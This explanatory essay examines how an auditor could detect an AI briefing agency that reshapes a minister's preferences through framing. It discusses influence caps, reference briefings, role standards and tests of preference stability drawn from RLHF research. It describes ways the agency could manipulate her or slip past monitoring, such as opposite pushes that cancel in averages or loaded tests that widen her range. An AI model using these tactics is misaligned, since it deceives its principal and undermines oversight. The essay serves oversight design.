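Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn this comparison into a limit. They accept that AI systems will change people's preferences, but they cap how far a system may move those preferences from the path they would have followed under a reference policy. The reference policy can be something other than inaction; for an AI that teaches, they suggest a human tutor.

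They define the gap at step t as

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

and require that

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

E_π[θ_t] is the person's expected preference at step t under the system's actual policy, E_π₀[θ_t] is the expected preference under the reference policy, and d measures the distance between them. δ_max caps that distance at any one step, and B caps its sum over all steps. Kanwal and Tran leave the reference policy, the distance measure and both caps for others to choose.

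In the clinic case, θ could be the smallest number of clinics that a sure plan must keep open for the minister to prefer it to the gamble. Suppose θ is 200 before the agency starts sending "kept" briefings, and the reference is a briefing with both figures. The auditor allows a gap of up to 15 clinics in any month and up to 30 in total. The figures below are invented.

| Month | Her number after the agency's briefings | Her number after reference briefings | Gap | Total so far |
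|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 191 | 199 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 187 | 197 | 10 | 22 |
| 4 | 184 | 196 | 12 | 34 |

After four months, the minister accepts a sure plan that keeps 16 fewer clinics than before. She would have accepted four fewer anyway, perhaps because of something she read in the newspaper, so the agency's wording accounts for the other 12. This gap stays below the monthly cap of 15 throughout, but the sum of the monthly gaps passes 30 in the fourth month, so the auditor would catch a slow push that the cap misses.

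If the agency stopped pushing and the gap stayed at 12 clinics, the formula's total would still rise by 12 a month, so it reflects how long the gap has lasted as well as its size. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but it caps the whole gap, so an agency could move her by 15 clinics in a single month. An auditor who cares about speed should instead cap the monthly increase in the gap, which is 4, 4, 2 and 2 in the table.

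A more serious weakness is that the formula compares averages, so opposite pushes cancel out. Suppose an agency is equally likely to favor the safe plan or the gamble, and words each briefing to promote the plan it favors. At the average rates for the disease problem, the minister chooses the safe plan 63 percent of the time after "kept" briefings and 41 percent after "closed" ones, or 52 percent overall. If she would also choose it 52 percent of the time after the reference briefing, the formula gives an influence of zero, even though the agency gets more approvals for whichever plan it favors. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence, because it compares the full range of outcomes, not only the average. The auditor can also solve the problem by calculating the gap separately for each plan the agency recommends.

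### One minister, two sets of briefings

The minister read only the agency's briefings, so the column for the reference briefings describes something that never happened. An auditor could estimate that column by giving the two kinds of briefing to two groups of similar officials. But if 63 percent of one group and 52 percent of the other would choose the safe plan, the auditor would need about 310 officials in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few ministries could spare that many, and the result would describe the average official, not the minister. For one minister, the auditor would again have to randomize across types of decision.

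The column for the agency's briefings is also hard to fill in. Someone has to ask the minister for her number every month, and Kanwal and Tran themselves say that eliciting a preference affects how it forms. The studies of matching and choosing suggest that the number she names may disagree with the plan she picks. Asking about both kinds of briefing in the same way helps, because any effect of the question that is the same for both doesn't change the gap between her answers.

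The auditor should measure influence at the moment of decision, by comparing what people sign after each briefing. If the "kept" wording affects the minister only while she is reading, she may sign Plan A on Monday because of it and show no gap when the auditor asks on Friday. Kanwal and Tran allow for this by suggesting that, when preferences can't be observed directly, one can compare the choices they lead to in a fixed situation. But signatures show only the immediate effect, so the auditor would also need a later test to find out whether the agency has changed her views for good.

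### Is there a neutral briefing?

Doing nothing is a poor reference for an agency whose job is to inform. Without a briefing, the minister would rely on newspapers, which also frame what they report. Carroll and colleagues' model also includes a person's beliefs in her state, so every fact that changed the minister's mind would count as influence. An agency that told her about a dangerous hospital ward would look worse by this measure than one that kept quiet.

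Carroll and colleagues faced a similar problem with the news reader, because a recommender always has to recommend something. They treated ordinary news as the equivalent of doing nothing and admitted that this was somewhat arbitrary. The auditor also has to pick another briefing as the reference, and the result depends heavily on which one. The table uses the same averages as before and assumes that 52 percent choose the safe plan after reading both figures.

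| Reference briefing | Influence of the "kept" briefing | Influence of the "closed" briefing |
|---|---|---|
| "Kept" | 0 points | 22 points |
| "Closed" | 22 points | 0 points |
| Both figures | 11 points | 11 points |

A briefing with both figures tends to remove the framing effect, which is a reason to choose it, but this doesn't show that people who read it choose what they wanted all along. If fuzzy-trace theory is right, the second figure just makes them decide in a different way. Someone also has to decide which figure comes first and whether to use a sentence or a table. The side-by-side briefing is therefore a third frame, consistent with Kanwal and Tran's claim that systems which structure interaction are never neutral.

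An agreed format is still the best reference for equivalence frames, because it leaves the agency less to choose. The minister can also approve the format before she knows which plans it will favor. The auditor can then compare every new briefing with that same format, much as the minister in the coffee example needed to keep the first cup. This measures how far the agency has moved her from where the agreed format would have left her, not how far she is from what she really wants.

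An agreed format doesn't help much with emphasis frames, because someone still has to select the facts. The reference for those frames would have to be a briefing written by an independent office with access to the same files. That office would have its own emphasis, and it could probably cover only a sample of decisions.

Even with a good reference briefing, measuring influence can't replace checking whether the agency obeys. An agency that ignored the minister's orders without changing her views would score zero. An agency could also score high without doing anything wrong, by giving her a good argument that the reference briefing left out. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing a system's effects with what would happen without it is the wrong test when people's existing preferences are harmful, as with addiction or discrimination. The auditor should treat a high score as a reason to read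 the briefings.

### How does she want to be influenced?

To separate good influence from bad, the auditor could ask the minister which kinds she accepts. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish two kinds of wish. A meta-preference is a wish about which preferences to have, such as wanting to be rid of racist instincts. A preference-change preference is a wish about how preferences form. For example, a minister might be happy for new evidence to turn her against the gamble but object if a choice of wording did it, even though she would end up with the same view.

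This can explain why we might judge Bob's and Diana's cases differently even though their numbers are the same. Diana may have asked for a trainer that pushes her, but Bob probably never asked for anyone to convert him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such wishes directly, because its reward functions score what happens at each step and not the change from one reward function to another.

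A minister could put her wishes into rules, such as requiring the agency to always give both figures, attach the signed order whenever it mentions an earlier decision, and tell her if it has changed how it describes a plan. The auditor can check whether the agency follows these rules by reading the briefings, without measuring anyone's preferences. The minister isn't well placed to check this herself, since people in the experiments on slanted news and swapped choices mostly noticed nothing.

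The rules cover only the tricks she thought of, so an agency that follows them all may still change what she wants. The rules are also preferences, so the agency could shape them if it briefs her on what they should be. Asking what she would want after calm reflection with full information doesn't help either. Franklin and colleagues point out that this ideal itself depends on a meta-preference, and some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

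Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If the minister cares deeply about rural patients and only mildly about the format of her briefings, the auditor should report that a briefing broke her format rule, but not assume that she would want to reverse a decision that protects those patients.

### Holding the agency to its role

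*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow the standards of their role instead of anyone's preferences. When a person changes her mind because she learned something, an AI can reasonably serve the better-informed preference. But a person's values can also drift, or change because she takes up a new way of life. Neither the old preference nor the new one is then better informed, so the AI can't use her preferences to decide which to serve.

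Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant as the standard for a general-purpose assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants. If the options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It allows for the person's values to change through reflection and exploration but doesn't manipulate those values, and it may refuse to harm others. They note that developers already train AI systems on something similar, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether it serves their own wishes.

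By this standard, a good briefing on the clinics would give both figures and explain that the choice depends on how the minister feels about risk. An auditor can require this even if the minister had no preference about the clinics before she read the briefing. Because the standard doesn't depend on her preferences, the agency can't lower it by changing them.

But the minister can't tell from a role standard whether the agency is doing what she wants. An agency could write exemplary briefings for years while its programs moved away from her priorities. The standard is also vague, because someone has to say which changes of mind are legitimate before a rule against manipulation can be applied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the content of such standards to agreement among the people affected. For the clinics, these would include patients and staff, so the minister's agency might be bound by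 rules that she didn't write and can't relax. If the agency's systems supplied those people's information, its framing could influence the rules too.

Measuring influence can show whether a role standard is strict enough. Suppose an agency's briefings meet every requirement, yet far more officials choose the safe plan after reading them than after reading an independent office's briefings on the same files. Either the agency or the independent office is steering readers in a way the standard doesn't cover. The auditor can compare the two texts to look for the difference.

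## How can a principal's preference be tested before it is used as a yardstick?

An auditor can't use a role standard to determine whether the agency's programs still match the minister's priorities. The auditor needs a baseline record of those priorities and, before relying on it, should find out whether the minister would give the same answer if asked again.

AI developers have this problem with thousands of people at once when they train models on annotators' ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of these ratings may not reflect a preference at all. They suggest ways to identify the ratings that do, most of which would also work on a minister.

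### Four kinds of answer

| Kind of answer | What happened | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no view but answered because someone asked | Discard it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | The person formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the question, or the form distorted the answer | Fix the question |
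| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the person's own values or tastes | Use it |

Ghafouri and colleagues take their examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which the researchers count as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because someone can see that reply as balanced or as evasive. When a chatbot repeated the user's words, one annotator scored the reply 47 one time and 1 another, and probably hadn't read it properly when they gave it 47.

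Researchers examined 44 cases in which the same person had given an identical reply scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and only 1 as a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled. They looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the results don't show that most ratings reflect no real preference. The classification also depended partly on the topic. They couldn't think of a plausible preference about greetings, so they classed every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude.

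### Asking again in a different way

One answer can't reveal which kind it is. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend asking more than once and changing something that shouldn't matter:

- Ask the same question later. Very different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- Reword the question without changing its meaning. Different answers suggest a constructed preference.
- Swap the order of the options. Different answers suggest that the person is putting in little effort.
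- Ask several questions about the same value. Unrelated answers suggest that the person has no settled position on it.

The score on each of the first three tests is the share of repeated questions on which the two answers agree. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues count answers within 15 points of each other as agreement.

The rewording test has been tried on ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which annotators in the United States scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Across three pairs of prompts judged equivalent, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

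A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and not everyone would agree. The first reactor prompt scored 15 points higher than the second on average, so many annotators may have considered it the worse request.

### Leaving out the inconsistent people

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. They also report that it moves average ratings by 13.2 points, but that figure is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

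The verdicts come from simulated panels of five people. According to the paper's appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent annotators, and on 11 when they included only the less consistent ones. Some verdicts were probably so close that any change of panel could change them.

A bigger problem is how the paper measures inconsistency. It compares how much a person's scores vary among different prompts on one theme with how much they vary among randomly chosen prompts, rather than comparing two answers to the same question. Suppose an annotator gives 5 to a question about locking a medicine cabinet and 95 to a request for help deceiving a child. Both concern child safety, so she may look inconsistent when she is making a careful distinction. The results show that whose ratings count matters a great deal, but not that the excluded ratings were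 meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering produces better models.

The auditor couldn't use this remedy anyway, because the minister is the only person whose wishes are in question. If her answers vary, the baseline has to include the variation.

### Consistent answers to the wrong question

An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same scores every time, even though the developer wanted to know whether the replies were emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no consistency test can detect this mismatch.

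Suppose the auditor asks the minister which clinic plan is more "acceptable". She takes this to mean acceptable to her party and picks Plan A every time, however the question is worded. The auditor records that she thinks Plan A is better for patients. Researchers with many annotators can look for groups that read a question differently, but an auditor with only one minister has to ask her what she took the question to mean.

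### How much do answers change in two weeks?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. They described the patients by eight features, such as the years of life each would gain, the number of children who depended on them and any past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. The analysis covers 404 people who passed all attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which together took up to two weeks.

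On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on which two patients they compared. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other, and less consistent when the trade-off was harder. If someone gives her usual answer to a hard question 80 percent of the time, and each answer is independent, two answers will differ 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An auditor who asks a minister a hard question twice should therefore expect her answers to differ about a third of the time, even if her views haven't changed.

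Taking longer to decide didn't make people more stable. If anything, slower answers went with slightly less stability.

Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both changed a lot than for people whose answers and priorities were both stable. The gap was 5 points with a single language model trained on everyone's answers. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training. An agency that learns a minister's priorities from her January decisions could therefore serve her badly by March, even if nobody has tried to steer her.

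Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices to tell which happened. Their participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions, so a minister's answers could be more or less stable.

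### The question can shift the answer

People with the same goal may answer differently depending on what the question draws their attention to. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. They then showed them pairs of short routes. One route might have collected more coins so far, while the other headed straight for the destination.

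One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly toward the paths that had earned more points so far. The question about decision-making had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Each group had only nine people, so these results are tentative.

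In another version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where each route would leave them. Instead, the question made their choices fit a model of good decision-making more closely. Even someone who words a question carefully may not know which way it will shift people's choices.

Showing each route's points total beside it had a clearer effect. People chose routes with higher totals more often, though nobody had told them to use the totals. Each group had about 40 people. A column in a briefing headed "clinics open after one year" might influence a minister in the same way.

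Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people express their wishes without changing the wishes. This distinction is clear in a game where the researchers have set the goal, but much less clear for a minister who is still deciding how much risk she will accept. The auditor should choose the wording of the question before the first test and keep it the same throughout, so that only the description of the plans changes.

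### If preferences are built, build them well

Slovic's advice to work as an architect comes from research on pricing nature. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, criticize surveys in which economists ask what people would pay for, say, a cleaner lake. People may care a great deal about the lake without having a sum of money in mind.

In one experiment, people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, compared with a standard loss of $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. Both groups gave nearly the same multiples of the standard. A death caused by alcohol was on average 0.91 times as serious as the standard in the first group and 0.89 times in the second. Taken literally, the first group valued that death at $910,000 and the second at $8,900. As in the wine-pricing experiment, the two groups agreed on the comparisons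 but not on the dollar amounts.

Gregory and colleagues recommend treating the survey as a kind of tutorial. The interviewer finds out which considerations matter to people and helps them think about each one before they state an overall value. People who give a single overall judgment on a complex question tend to ignore some considerations without realizing it. The interviewer should also exclude considerations that are irrelevant to the survey's purpose. For example, someone's wish to punish a company she detests for an oil spill doesn't change how much damage the oil did.

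Before asking the minister to choose a plan for the clinics, an interviewer would ask her about travel times, waiting times, cost and the risk of losing everything. The interviewer would leave out which party holds the seats where the clinics are.

Gregory and colleagues also want fewer people to refuse to answer. In one survey, 35 percent of people refused to name a sum for cleaner air or said zero, although their other answers showed that they valued it highly. An auditor should be more willing than they are to accept a refusal. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change dramatically when people can say "I don't know". The auditor needs to know if the minister has no view on a plan, and a form that forces her to choose would hide this.

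Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, call for a "building code", guidelines for avoiding faults when people construct a preference. They say the code should depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. To predict what the minister will sign next month, the auditor should show her the kind of briefing she will get. To establish what the agency should aim for, the auditor should give her both figures, enough time and a chance to consider each issue separately. A baseline for drift serves the second purpose. But even a careful interviewer can influence her, so the auditor should test the resulting preference.

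### A test for the clinic minister

Suppose the auditor wants to know how many clinics a sure plan must keep open before the minister prefers it to the one-third chance of keeping all 600. At each of four sittings, two weeks apart, the minister chooses between the gamble and each of five sure plans, which keep 160, 180, 200, 220 and 240 clinics open. The wording and the order of the options change between sittings.

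She also rates every plan from 0 to 100. The auditor uses the ratings to tell a firm choice from a near tie and to find any case where she chooses one plan but rates the other higher. Each sitting includes unrelated questions and an attention check, in which she chooses between keeping 200 clinics for certain and keeping 190 for certain. If she picks 190, the auditor discards that sitting.

The table shows invented results for two ministers. The last two columns give the smallest sure plan that each minister chose over the gamble.

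| Sitting | Wording | Listed first | First minister | Second minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Kept | Sure plan | 200 | 180 |
| Week 3 | Closed | Gamble | 200 | 220 |
| Week 5 | Closed | Sure plan | 200 | 220 |
| Week 7 | Kept | Gamble | 200 | 200 |

The "kept" wording comes first and last so that a steady change of mind over the seven weeks won't look like an effect of wording.

The first minister's answers give a point baseline of 200 clinics, while the second minister's give a range. She always prefers the gamble to keeping 160 clinics and keeping 220 to the gamble, but her choices at 180 and 200 vary. Her answers average 190 after the "kept" wording and 220 after the "closed" wording, compared with 200 when the sure plan comes first and 210 when the gamble does. The wording therefore seems to affect her more than the order of the options, though four sittings are too few to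 be certain.

This test applies the idea of a frame-robust ranking to time and option order as well as wording. If the principal's ratings contradict one of her choices, the auditor should treat that comparison as unsettled too. The auditor can then judge the agency's actions.

| What the agency does | First minister | Second minister |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 160 clinics instead of taking the gamble | Flag | Flag |
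| Keeps 180 clinics instead of taking the gamble | Flag | Unsettled |
| Takes the gamble when it could have kept 200 | Flag | Unsettled |
| Takes the gamble when it could have kept 240 | Flag | Flag |

One flag could be a mistake, but a growing number would be evidence of drift. In the unsettled cases, the agency should give the minister both figures and ask her to decide.

### Has she changed her mind?

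Suppose the minister signs the sure plan in March and the gamble in June, after a briefing with different wording. If a change of wording alone would produce this switch 43 percent of the time (the estimated share of development officials who followed the wording), and a real change of mind would produce it 90 percent of the time, the switch is only about 2.1 times as likely if she has changed her mind (90 ÷ 43). That gives the auditor limited reason to update the baseline at once.

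If the auditor previously thought there was a one in five chance that she had changed her mind, the odds were 1 to 4. They are now about 2.1 to 4, or a 34 percent chance, so it is still more likely that she hasn't.

Repeating the test would provide better evidence. Suppose she used to choose the sure plan after both wordings and now chooses the gamble after both. If this would happen 80 percent of the time with a real change of mind and 5 percent of the time without one, it is 16 times as likely if she has changed her mind. The odds would go from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, and the auditor would have good reason to update the baseline. (Apart from the 43 percent, these figures are invented.)

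### Cost, memory and a range that is too wide

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of questions would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. A thorough study, with repeated questions, rewording and interviews, would add at least 50 percent. For a minister, the main burden is time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated questions to judge one person's consistency. The clinic test has 15, because the minister answers five questions again at each of three later sittings. If each of the four sittings takes 15 minutes, she spends an hour on one type of decision. That is reasonable for decisions that come up often or are hard to reverse, but she couldn't do it for everything she signs.

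She may also remember her answers and repeat them to seem consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest putting at least 20 other questions between repeats, or waiting one to two weeks for a full retest. A longer gap gives her more time to forget, but also more time to change her mind. The auditor could disguise the question by replacing clinics with schools, but she might accept a different level of risk for schools. During the test, nobody should remind her what she said before, since research on choice blindness shows that people often accept a false account of their own choices.

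A wide range could hide drift. The agency could take the gamble one year when it could have kept 200 clinics, then keep only 180 the next year, and both choices would fall within the second minister's range. As with the trimmed version of Plan A, the auditor can catch this by comparing the 180 clinics with the 200 the agency could have kept. But if the minister's range ran from 100 to 400 clinics, almost nothing the agency did would count as drift. The auditor should then report that this question has no usable baseline, and rely on limits on how far the agency's briefings may influence her.

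### Who writes the test?

The agency has more freedom when the minister's answers vary widely, so it has a reason to want them to vary. If its own systems wrote the test, they could use loaded wording that made her look undecided. Someone outside the agency should write the questions, and two people who favor different plans should agree that both versions mean the same thing.

After the last sitting, the auditor should also show the minister both versions side by side and ask whether they describe the same plans. If she says she learned something from the "closed" version that she didn't learn from the "kept" version, she was answering two different questions, and the auditor shouldn't count her different answers as instability.
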